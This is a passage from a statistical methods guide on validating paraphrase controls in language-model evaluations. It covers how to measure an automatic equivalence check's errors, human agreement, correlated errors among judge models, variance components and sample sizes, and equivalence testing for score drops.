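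The labelled sample should include paraphrases that the check rejected. In *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), native speakers of four languages judged both accepted and rejected paraphrases, but many studies label only the accepted ones. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five people judged 1,072 pairs of reworded questions and agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of them, depending on the question set. Apparently the check had already accepted all these pairs, so the figures don't show how many good paraphrases it rejected.

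*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports agreement above 92% on about 1,250 pairs. Three of its four question sets have exactly the same number of pairs as those in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, so the two papers probably share their labels and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Agreement seems to be lowest on the fourth set, which contains competition maths. A check that works on factual questions may do worse on other material, so experimenters should label pairs from their own texts.

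Researchers should also keep the pairs used to tune a check separate from the pairs used to measure its errors. Chataigner and colleagues chose the similarity threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, measured against human labels. This is sensible, but a threshold fitted to one sample will usually look better on that sample than on new text.

### How many bad paraphrases get through

The two error rates don't by themselves show how many of the accepted paraphrases are bad. That also depends on how many were bad to begin with. If b is the share of bad paraphrases before the check, then for the check above:

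bad share among accepted = 0.15b / (0.15b + 0.95(1 − b))

| Bad before the check | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Bad share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 855 | 15 | 1.7% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 570 | 60 | 9.5% |

The same check lets through more than five times the share of errors in the second case. This matters when an experimenter validates a check on light paraphrases and then uses it on heavy ones, which are more likely to have lost some of the meaning.

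The acceptance rate gives a warning. In the first case the check accepts 87% of the paraphrases, and in the second only 63%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening to work backwards from such a rate:

good share before the check = (acceptance rate − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15)

With an acceptance rate of 63%, this gives 0.48/0.80, so 60% of the paraphrases are good. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to set a limit in advance. If an experimenter will tolerate at most 10% bad paraphrases before filtering, this check should reject at most about 13% of all paraphrases, and the experimenter should investigate if it rejects clearly more.

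Both calculations assume that the check has the same error rates on the new texts as on the labelled ones. Any uncertainty in those rates also carries over to the results. If the check accepts six of 40 bad paraphrases, its estimated false-acceptance rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 29%. If 40% of all the paraphrases were bad, the proportion of bad ones among those accepted could be between about 5% and 17%.

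Labelling more pairs would narrow this range, but bad paraphrases are usually scarce. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample of about ten pairs of each kind and using it to decide which kind to label more of. An experimenter who can't find enough bad paraphrases can write some on purpose, for example by dropping a condition or changing a number. The check's error rate on these applies only to the types of error the experimenter thought of.

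### Inspecting the accepted paraphrases

A more direct method is to have people inspect a random sample of the accepted paraphrases. If they find no change of meaning in n pairs, the error rate among accepted paraphrases is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 2% for 150 pairs.

The rule follows from the chance of a clean sample. If a fraction p of the accepted paraphrases are bad, n random pairs will all be good with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

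(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation is slightly too cautious for small samples. When ten pairs contain no errors, the exact upper limit on the error rate is 26%, so inspecting ten paraphrases, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does, can't rule out an error rate of one in four.

If the inspection finds one bad paraphrase, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and if it finds two, to about 6.3/n. For 150 pairs, these are roughly 3% and 4%. Removing those bad paraphrases doesn't bring the limit back to 2%, because the rest of the accepted paraphrases probably contain more like them.

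The rule applies only if the pairs are independent. If 150 pairs consist of five paraphrases of each of 30 texts, and one text has a sentence that paraphrasers always get wrong, the errors will come in groups and the true limit will be higher. It is safer to inspect one paraphrase from each of 150 texts.

The rule also assumes that people notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit for 150 clean pairs is 2.5% instead of 2%. An experimenter can estimate the share of errors people notice by mixing deliberately faulty pairs into the sample.

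### How far people agree

People often disagree about whether one text paraphrases another, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a check's errors. Raw agreement can make the raters look more consistent than they are. If two raters each accept 90% of pairs at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

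If these raters agree on 91% of the pairs, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar scale and works for any number of raters.

Raters agree more when the question is narrow. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three people judged whether two prompts asked for the same evaluation task, with a kappa of 0.78 and an alpha of 0.81. In *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen asked up to 21 people whether the host of a news interview had paraphrased the guest. Alpha was only 0.19 to 0.32, although the raters had taken a 15-minute training course. A single rater matched the majority of the others 65% to 72% of the time, depending on the set of pairs. When one guest said that maybe the money would help and the host replied that it couldn't hurt, nine of 20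 raters called the reply a paraphrase. Ambiguous speech is harder to judge than a study guide, so these figures probably underestimate agreement in most paraphrase controls.

Some published figures make agreement look higher by comparing each rater with the final label, which the same raters helped to decide. The *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* (2021) reports a kappa of 0.62 against the final label but only 0.41 between pairs of raters. *PARADE* (2020), whose raters had expertise in computer science, reports 0.65, also against the majority label.

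Agreement within a group doesn't show that the group is applying the right standard. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* had five experts and 50 other participants rate paraphrases. Kappa was 0.66 among the experts and 0.79 among the others, but only 0.41 between the two groups. For a technical guide, an experimenter should therefore get at least some labels from specialists, even if non-specialists agree with each other more.

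Pairs of very similar sentences are especially hard for automatic checks. In *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a semantics researcher and a student labelled such pairs, with moderate to high agreement between them. Labels from a Llama model showed only slight agreement with theirs, and labels from a classifier trained to detect paraphrases showed almost none.

Raters benefit from clear instructions. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) listed for its raters what counts as a change of meaning, such as a reversed comparison or a swapped subject and object, and told them not to reject a paraphrase for its wording, word order or style. At least two people should label each pair independently, without knowing the reader's scores. If they still disagree after discussion, the cautious choice is to count the pair as a change of meaning and report how the result differs if it is counted as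 equivalent.

### From bad paraphrases to the reader's score

The error rate matters because bad paraphrases can move the score. Suppose that the result is an average over many paraphrases, that a fraction e of them changed the meaning, and that each such change can move its paraphrase's score by at most L points. The average can then be wrong by at most:

largest bias = e × L

Suppose the invented study-guide scores are averages over many guides. The reader scored 80% with the optimised guides, 72% with their paraphrases and 40% with no guide. The worst paraphrase lowers the reader's score by 40 points if it is useless, or by 80 if it is so misleading that the reader gets everything wrong. The table uses three error rates from this section: the limit from 150 clean pairs, the share that gets through when 40% are bad, and the limit from ten clean pairs.

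| e | Largest bias if L = 40 | Largest bias if L = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 9.5% | 3.8 points | 7.6 points |
| 26% | 10.4 points | 20.8 points |

If the error rate is 2%, changes of meaning explain at most 1.6 of the 8 lost points, so at least 6.4 must have another cause. If it is 26%, they could explain the whole drop, so the bound doesn't help. If it is 9.5%, whether they could explain the whole drop depends on L. The bound is most useful for large drops, because even an error rate of 2% could account for most of a 1-point drop.

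Bad paraphrases can also hide a drop. If some of them added helpful facts, the score may stay at 80% even though a quirk has gone. The same bound limits how large a drop they could have hidden. When the experimenter subtracts the loss on the plain guides, both sets of paraphrases contain errors, and in the worst case the two biases add up. The plain guides add 20 points over no guide, so if e is 2% and a bad paraphrase is at worst useless, their bias is at most 0.4 points. Adding the 0.8 points for the optimised guides gives a total bias of at most 1.2 points, so the 5-point loss specific to the optimised wording is between 3.8 and 6.2 points after allowing for these errors.

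The value of e should be the upper limit from the inspection, not the best estimate. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged 100 paraphrased pieces of reasoning in each of three subjects. It rated 98% as equivalent in science, 93% in maths and 92% in logic. Two errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate as high as about 6%. If scores could be 50 points lower on bad paraphrases, the bound for science is about 3 points, not 1. This bound still assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct.

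Most bad paraphrases lower the score by far less than L, so the bound usually overstates their effect. When it is too loose, the experimenter can recalculate the effect using only pairs that people approved. Suppose people inspect 200 of the optimised guides' paraphrases and approve 185. The experimenter compares the reader's scores on those 185 paraphrases with its scores on their originals. If the drop is still about 8 points, changes of meaning were not the main cause, but if it shrinks to 2, they probably were.

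Keeping the originals matched is important because the 185 approved pairs may come from easier guides. The new estimate will also be noisier because it uses fewer texts. *Same Question, Different Answers* used a version of this test with models as judges instead of people. It kept only paraphrases that several judge models all accepted, and the differences in performance between wordings persisted. This evidence is useful, but weaker than evidence based on human approval if the judges share errors.

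### How a strict filter can keep the quirk

Raising the threshold lowers e, but it can also bias the test towards finding no quirk, because cautious rewrites are the easiest to recognise as equivalent.

Suppose a paraphraser produces 100 faithful paraphrases, 50 light and 50 heavy. The light ones keep a quirk worth 8 points and the heavy ones remove it, so the average loss is 4 points. A strict filter accepts 95% of the light paraphrases and 30% of the heavy ones:

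| | Faithful paraphrases | Accepted | Loss in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 | 47.5 | 0 points |
| Heavy | 50 | 15 | 8 points |
| Average loss | 4 points | 1.9 points | |

The filter has cut the measured loss by about half without letting through any bad paraphrases. The 3/n rule and the e × L bound would both miss this reduction, because they cover only bad paraphrases that get through.

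A strict filter can reject most of the truly equivalent pairs. The filter in *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found only about 6.5% of them in its test. *Guarding the Meaning* defends this as a reasonable trade for training data, where a bad pair does more harm than a missing good one. In a paraphrase control, however, the missing pairs may be the ones that removed the quirk. Strictness also varies with the text. In Gisler and colleagues' study, a second judge would have accepted 8% to 9% of the first judge's rejections for unrelated sentences, but 36% to 52% for the hostile sentences.

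Some strict checks do less damage. *Extracting and filtering paraphrases by bridging natural language inference and paraphrasing* (2021) applied a two-way entailment test to two well-known paraphrase collections. People who reviewed the removed pairs found that typically more than 90% differed in meaning. The rest were good paraphrases, some of which the entailment models had judged too strictly.

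To test whether the filter favors light rewrites, an experimenter can have people label some of the rejected paraphrases and compare those that preserve the meaning with the paraphrases that passed. If the wrongly rejected ones share much less wording with the original, the filter is selecting light rewrites, and the experimenter should score the reader on the wrongly rejected ones too. If the score drops more on them than on the paraphrases that passed, the main result understates the effect of wording.

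Repairing rejected paraphrases also reduces the bias. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, native speakers corrected faulty paraphrases instead of discarding them, and the data set marks the corrected ones. In a paraphrase control, the corrector should restore the lost meaning without copying the original phrase, which may contain the quirk.

### Judges that share blind spots

A judge related to the paraphraser may miss the same changes in meaning. If a paraphraser turns "may shorten recovery" into "shortens recovery" because it gives little weight to "may", a related judge may rate the two phrases as equivalent for the same reason. Research on correlated errors suggests that using a judge from another developer, or a panel of several judges, helps less than expected.

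*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied models' multiple-choice answers from two large collections. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first collection, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% of the time in the second, where guessing would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when from different companies.

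Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to equivalence checking. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels for each pair. The number of effective votes depends on k, the number of judges, and r, the average correlation between their errors:

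effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

Many of these pairs were ambiguous even to people, so the error rates are higher than they would be for a clear study guide. But ambiguity doesn't explain the correlation, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Adding more judges hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges on the same kinds of task were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes by a similar measure.

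The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to use a judge from a different model family. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was only 0.047 higher for models from the same family, and the three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. A different type of system may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of judge. None of these studies had a model judge its own family's paraphrases, where shared blind spots could matter more. Using an unrelated judge is still an easy precaution, but it can't replace human labels.

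Requiring two judges to approve each paraphrase also helps less when they share errors. If each judge accepts 15% of bad paraphrases and their errors are independent, only 2.25% get past both. If the second judge accepts 60% of the bad ones that the first accepted, 9% get through. Requiring both approvals also rejects more good paraphrases than either judge would alone, even when it removes few of the errors.

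For the same reason, people should inspect a random sample of all accepted paraphrases, not just those on which the judges disagree. In Kohli's experiment, 29 of the wrong labels were unanimous, so a person who saw only disputed pairs would have missed them.

### What to publish

For others to check a claim of equivalence, a paper should publish:

- the written definition of a change of meaning, including whether emphasis and tone count
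- the name and version of every paraphraser and judge, their prompts and thresholds, and any known relation between them
- how many paraphrases each paraphraser wrote, and how many each stage of filtering removed, separately for optimised and plain texts
- how the experimenter drew the labelled sample, how many pairs it contained, and how many of those the check had rejected
- who the raters were, what they knew about the experiment, and how often they agreed with each other, as both a percentage and a chance-corrected figure
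- the share of good and of bad paraphrases that the check accepted, with uncertainty intervals
- the upper limit on bad paraphrases among those accepted, the assumed value of L, and the resulting bound
- the main result for human-approved pairs alone
- the overlap in wording with the original for accepted paraphrases and for good ones that the check rejected
- all the pairs with their labels, including rejected ones, and with any human corrections marked.

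## How many paraphrases, texts and paraphrasers a test needs

Even if every paraphrase preserves the original meaning, the measured drop in score depends partly on chance. Another set of study guides, another round of paraphrasing or a second attempt at the same exam would each give a slightly different number. The result is more reliable when the experiment includes more study guides, rounds of paraphrasing and exam attempts.

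### Three sources of variation

Suppose an experiment has n texts, k paraphrases of each, and m answers from the reader model for each paraphrase. In the simplest case, each text goes with one question, as when a piece of reasoning belongs to one maths problem. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The drop varies for three reasons, and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) measures the variation from each.

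- **Texts differ.** Some depend more on their wording than others. T is the standard deviation of the true drop from one text to another.
- **Paraphrases of one text differ.** One may keep a stock phrase that another removes. P is the standard deviation of their true scores around the average for that text.
- **Repeated answers differ.** Most models choose their words partly at random, so a reader can get a question right once and wrong the next time. E is the standard deviation of a single answer's score around the average for that paraphrase.

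If the three are independent, the variance of the average drop is:

variance of the mean drop = T²/n + P²/(nk) + E²/(nkm)

The formula divides each source's squared standard deviation by the number of times the experiment samples that source, which is n for texts, nk for paraphrases and nkm for answers. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical chance error in the average drop. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured drop.

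For example, suppose T is 0.20, P is 0.15 and E is 0.40. With 50 texts, five paraphrases of each and four answers per paraphrase, the variance is 0.04/50 + 0.0225/250 + 0.16/1,000, which equals 0.00105. The standard error is 0.032, or 3.2 points.

| Texts (n) | Paraphrases of each (k) | Answers per paraphrase (m) | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
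| 50 | 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 800 | 2.3 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 800 | 1.7 points |

Adding texts helps more than adding paraphrases because each new text also adds a new paraphrase and new answers, which reduces all three terms. In the first design, differences between texts cause about three quarters of the variance. With 50 texts, no number of paraphrases or answers could bring the standard error below 2.8 points. The third design uses a fifth as many answers as the first and is almost as precise.

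Treating the 1,000 answers in the first design as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points, less than half the correct figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of this mistake on ordinary tests of language models. In DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once the calculation allowed for the grouping. Similarly, if the 200 texts in a paraphrase control come from 20 documents, the number of independent texts is closer to 20 than to 200.

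The formula also assumes that the experimenter knows the scores on the original texts precisely. If the reader answers only m₀ times after each original, the variance grows by E²/(nm₀). With m₀ = 4, the standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.3 points in the first design and from 2.3 to 2.7 in the fourth.

According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), when two models take the same test, randomness in their answers typically adds more noise to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions does. A paraphrase control makes a similar comparison, with two versions of a text instead of two models. Setting the reader's temperature to 0 makes its answers repeatable, but Miller advises against doing this to reduce noise. A reader that gets a question right 55% of the time at its normal setting may get it right every time at a temperature of 0, and a tiny change of wording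 could then make it get the question wrong every time. The lower temperature moves the randomness from E into T and P, and the experiment no longer describes the reader as people normally use it.

Two common calculations need more data than measuring the drop alone. Subtracting the drop on plain texts adds the variances of the two drops, so if each drop has a standard error of 2.3 points, the difference has a standard error of 3.2. Bringing that back to 2.3 would take twice as many texts of both kinds. Calculating the retained share divides the drop's standard error by the gain. With a gain of 20 points, a standard error of 3.2 points becomes 0.16, before allowing for uncertainty in the gain.

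### A single text

Sometimes there is only one text to test. For example, a company may want to know whether the effect of its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) comes from the prompt's content or its wording. The company can't sample more texts, so T is irrelevant and the result applies only to that prompt.

The experimenter can still vary the paraphrases. Leaving answer noise aside, the 95% interval for the average drop is:

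interval = measured drop ± 1.96 × P/√k

With P at 0.15, an interval of ±5 points needs k = (1.96 × 0.15/0.05)², or about 35 paraphrases. Narrowing it to ±2.5 points takes about 140.

Ignoring answer noise is reasonable for a system prompt because the reader can answer hundreds of different questions after each paraphrase. If it answers 400 and E is 0.40, the noise in the average is 2 points, and the required number rises from 35 to 36. With four answers per paraphrase, it would rise to about 96. The questions must be the same for every paraphrase and for the original, or differences in difficulty will look like effects of wording.

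The 35 paraphrases also have to be distinct. If ten of them are nearly identical, the experiment contains fewer than 35 independent rewrites, and the interval will be too narrow.

An average can hide a few large losses. If 33 of the 35 paraphrases don't lower the score and the other two lower it by 30 points each, the average drop is only 1.7 points. *Efficient multiprompt evaluation of LLMs* introduced PromptEval, a method that estimates the distribution of a model's scores over many prompt templates without running every question with every template. The paper suggests reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles as well as the median. With 35 paraphrases, an experimenter can list all the scores and look at what the two worst paraphrases have in common.

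### Paraphrasers as a sample

Thousands of paraphrases from one model show precisely how that model's paraphrases affect the reader, but not how another paraphraser's would, because they all share that model's habits. A claim about paraphrasing in general therefore requires a sample of paraphrasers, just as a claim about texts in general requires a sample of texts.

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem. A researcher who shows 20 words to 200 people can generalise to other people but not necessarily to other words. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that researchers call a factor random when they regard the examples in a study as a sample from a larger population they want to draw conclusions about. For instance, people who study reasoning usually care about logical arguments in general, not only the ones they used. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise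 Comparisons?* warns that averaging over the stimuli, the items shown to participants, may lead to conclusions that hold only for those stimuli.

One traditional remedy is to run two analyses, one by participants and one by items. *Taking advantage of between- and within-participant variability?* traces this practice to a proposal by Clark, whose 1973 critique of language research made the problem widely known. However, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain-scanning experiments, notes that separate analyses still produce too many false positives and recommends a single statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as random factors.

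In a paraphrase control, the corresponding model would treat texts and paraphrasers as random factors. If D is the standard deviation of the average drop from one paraphraser to another, and the experiment uses q paraphrasers equally, the variance gains a fourth term:

variance for paraphrasers in general = D²/q + T²/n + P²/(nk) + E²/(nkm)

Adding texts, paraphrases or answers doesn't reduce D²/q. Suppose D is 3 points. The design with 200 texts, one paraphrase of each and four answers has a standard error of 2.3 points for a claim about its one paraphraser, but 3.8 points for a claim about paraphrasers in general. Dividing the same 200 texts among four paraphrasers lowers the standard error for the general claim to 2.7 points with no additional answers. Having all four rewrite every text requires more paraphrases but gives a better estimate of D, and the crossed design described earlier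 can then test whether relatedness explains the differences between paraphrasers.

If D were 6 points instead of 3, an experiment with one paraphraser would have a standard error of at least 6 points for a general claim, however many texts it used.

Messing (2026) showed the same problem with judge models in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The study used 4,676 pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, and the target was the average result over three judges and five versions of the prompt. A 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, it contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt.

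Messing also used the method to plan a safety test with 141 items. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Nearly all the benefit came from adding judges, because scores varied far more between judges than between prompts. The balance may differ for paraphrasers, but repeating answers can't make up for using only one paraphraser.

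Researchers could reasonably treat paraphrasers as a fixed factor instead of a random one. Messing treats judge models as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately and seldom want to generalise to all possible judges. The same is often true of paraphrasers. Four well-known models from four developers are not a random sample, and they may paraphrase in similar ways. D is also hard to estimate from only four paraphrasers. If differences between them account for most of the error, the 95% interval should extend about 3.2 standard errors each way instead of 1.96.

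With only two or three paraphrasers, it is more honest to report each result separately and limit the claim to those paraphrasers. If all three give a drop of 7 to 9 points, readers can judge how likely a fourth would be to give a different result. The formula becomes useful with ten or more paraphrasers, including some human writers.

### How much scores vary in practice

The values of T, P and E in these examples are invented. Published measurements are mostly of test questions and general instructions rather than optimised texts, but they give an idea of the likely range.

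*Don't Measure Once* (2026) credits Mizrahi and colleagues with showing in 2024 that tests based on one prompt are unreliable, and with recommending several prompts and several runs. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate how many rewordings a test needs in *ReliableEval*.

The most relevant measurements come from *Same Question, Different Answers*, which gave 13 models reworded versions of questions from four tests. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but the results for individual questions were much less stable. The last column of the table gives the share of questions whose result changed with the wording. For SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, two sets of factual questions, declining to answer and answering wrongly count as different results. GSM8K contains school maths problems.

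| Model and test | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy over all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 30% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 39% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 48% |

Losses on some questions cancelled gains on others, as a large P and a small average drop would produce. An experimenter who tried one paraphrase on a handful of texts could easily find a drop or a rise by chance. However, the models answered without randomness, so some of the conflicts may come from borderline questions that any small disturbance would flip.

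The GSM8K results may also reflect faulty paraphrases. Average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, although they differ greatly in size and ability. Information lost in paraphrasing is a likely cause of such similar drops. Taking each model's most common result across the wordings removed most of the loss for most models (GPT-4.1 ended only 0.4 points below its original score), which is what would happen if a minority of the paraphrases were faulty. This explanation is uncertain because the study did check its paraphrases. If it is right, adding more samples would not reduce the bias from bad paraphrases.

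*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice tests, using three kinds of paraphrase. The largest drop in score from the original wording, averaged over the tests, was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and between 0 and 1.2 for six open models. Readers evidently differ a lot, so a value of P measured on one may be badly wrong for another.

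Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers came from the form of the prompt and how much from the difficulty of the question. In most of the open models, form accounted for about half. That figure is too high for P because it includes the effects of typos and stray punctuation, which did far more damage than paraphrasing. It also includes answer noise (E), because each model answered each version only once. Separating P from E requires at least two answers to the same paraphrase.

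Averaging over many questions makes the effect of wording look much smaller. Messing gave models questions from MMLU with four versions of the instructions. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Differences in the instructions caused 2.7% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of questions caused about 80%. A plan based on these estimates added new questions first, and new instructions only after the questions ran out. Asking every question three times instead, with one set of instructions, gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

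Messing wrote a fifth version of the instructions that left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses to it ran on and were cut off. If Messing had kept this version and counted those responses as wrong, the instructions would have appeared to cause 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%. One faulty paraphrase can make a reader look extremely sensitive to wording.

Scoring can create variation too. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring, which may mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it unexpectedly. When a language model graded the answers, the standard deviation of accuracy across paraphrased prompts was only 1.8 points for one older model and 1.0 for another. If P were 1.8 points for a system prompt, 13 paraphrases would give an interval of ±1 point. But an optimised prompt may be more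 sensitive than an ordinary one, because optimisation could have fitted it to how the reader reacts to particular words.

### Showing that there is no drop

Researchers usually call a drop statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. They often report a drop that fails this test as no drop, which is a mistake. Suppose the measured drop is 1 point with a standard error of 3.2. The 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 7.3 points. It includes zero, but it also includes a drop of 7 points, more than a third of a 20-point gain. A smaller experiment would have an even wider interval, making it easier to find no significant drop.

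To show that a drop is negligible, the experimenter first has to decide what counts as negligible. The equivalence margin is the largest change that will count as no change, and the experimenter fixes it before seeing any scores. Two one-sided tests then start from the assumption that the true change is at least as large as the margin, and look for evidence against it in each direction. For a measured drop d, a standard error s and a margin M:

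1. To rule out a true drop of M or more, calculate (M − d)/s.
2. To rule out a true rise of M or more, calculate (M + d)/s.
3. Conclude that the scores are equivalent if both results exceed 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The second test is needed because a paraphrase can also raise the score. With a drop of 1 point and a margin of 5, the two main designs give different conclusions:

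| Design | Standard error | (5 − 1)/s | (5 + 1)/s | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 texts, 5 paraphrases, 4 answers | 3.2 | 1.25 | 1.88 | −4.3 to 6.3 | Inconclusive |
| 200 texts, 1 paraphrase, 4 answers | 2.3 | 1.74 | 2.61 | −2.8 to 4.8 | Equivalent |

The scores pass both tests exactly when the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin, so that interval is a convenient way to report the result. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

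The second design passes narrowly. If the reader answered only four times after each original, the standard error would be 2.7 points, the first ratio would fall to 1.48, and the result would be inconclusive again.

The first design could not have passed, because its 90% interval extends 5.3 points each way and can't fit inside a margin of 5 even if the measured drop is exactly zero. An experimenter can find this out before starting. The second design could pass, but would do so only about 40% of the time if there were truly no drop. For an 80% chance of passing when there is no true drop, the standard error has to be at most M/2.93, which is 1.7 points for a margin of 5.

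A drop can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If the drop is 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, wording almost certainly has some effect, but the effect is smaller than the experimenter had decided to care about. The report should state both facts.

### From a pilot to a full experiment

A pilot is a small first run that estimates T, P and E. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes one for ordinary tests, which runs 100 random questions ten times each and compares the variation between repeated answers with the variation between questions. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) similarly estimates the spread from 64 initial runs, then uses a formula to calculate how many runs are needed to reach a chosen margin of error. A pilot for a paraphrase control needs an extra level, because it has to separate the variation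 between paraphrases from the variation between repeated answers.

The margin should depend on how the result will be used. If the gain is 20 points, passing a test with a 5-point margin still allows wording to account for up to a quarter of it. Ruling out a smaller contribution requires a smaller margin and a larger experiment. The most bias that bad paraphrases could introduce should be subtracted from the margin before testing.

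**Step 2** is a pilot with 30 texts and three paraphrases of each. Collecting four answers after each original and four after each paraphrase gives 480 answers. The texts should be chosen at random from those planned for the full experiment.

**3. Estimate the variances**, starting with the answers. The average variance of the answers to the same paraphrase estimates E². Next, calculate the average score for each paraphrase, and find the variance of these averages within each text. Averaged over the texts, this gives a figure V that still contains some answer noise, so:

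P² = V − E²/m

Finally, find the variance of the drop from text to text. Calling this W:

T² = W − V/k − E²/m₀

Suppose the pilot gives E² = 0.16, V = 0.0625 and W = 0.1008. Then P² is 0.0625 − 0.04 = 0.0225, and T² is 0.1008 − 0.0208 − 0.04 = 0.04. So P is 0.15 and T is 0.20, as in the first example. This use of E² assumes that answers vary about as much after paraphrases as after originals.

Estimates from a pilot are rough. With 30 texts, the true value of W could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate, so it is sensible to plan for a value above the estimate. An estimate of P² or T² can be negative by chance, which usually means that the true value is small compared with the noise, not that it is zero.

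**4. Choose k and m.** The best numbers depend on costs as well as variances. Leaving aside the answers to the originals, the cheapest way to reach a given standard error is:

k = (P/T) × √(cost of a text / cost of a paraphrase)

m = (E/P) × √(cost of a paraphrase / cost of an answer)

The work of making a paraphrase includes checking its meaning. If a checked paraphrase takes as much work as two answers, m is 2.67 × 1.41, or about 4. If a text takes as much work as two paraphrases, k is 0.75 × 1.41, or about 1. Five paraphrases of each text would be best only if a new text took about 44 times as much work as a paraphrase. That could happen if each text required a separate training run, but is unlikely if a writer model can produce another text in a minute.

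**5. Calculate n.** With one paraphrase and four answers to each version of a text, each text contributes a variance of 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.1425. The last two terms are the answer noise for the paraphrase and the original. Dividing the total by 0.017², the square of the required standard error, gives about 490 texts, which need about 3,900 answers. If that is too many, the experimenter can decide whether a smaller experiment would be precise enough. With 100 texts, the standard error is 3.8 points, and the smallest margin with an 80% chance of success is about 11 points.

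**6. Dividing the texts among paraphrasers.** Texts should be assigned at random so that no paraphraser gets the easier ones. If the claim is about paraphrasers in general, the pilot should also include several of them, because D² may be the largest term.

**7. The numbers should be fixed before the experiment is run.** Adding texts until the result becomes significant, or until it passes the equivalence tests, raises the chance of a false conclusion above the stated 5%. The pilot's average drop should not be used to choose the margin or decide when to stop.

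After the full run, the experimenter should recalculate the variances from the complete data, because the standard error depends on those and not on the pilot's estimates. Subsampling is a simple extra check. *Don't Measure Once* used ten runs of each query to AI search engines and drew 2,000 random subsets of every smaller size to see how many runs would have been enough. An experimenter can subsample whole texts in the same way. If the pilot's estimates were right, the drops in two random halves of the 490 texts should differ by more than 6.7 points in only about one split in 20. If gaps that large are clearly more common, the results vary more than the pilot suggested, and the standard error is larger than planned.
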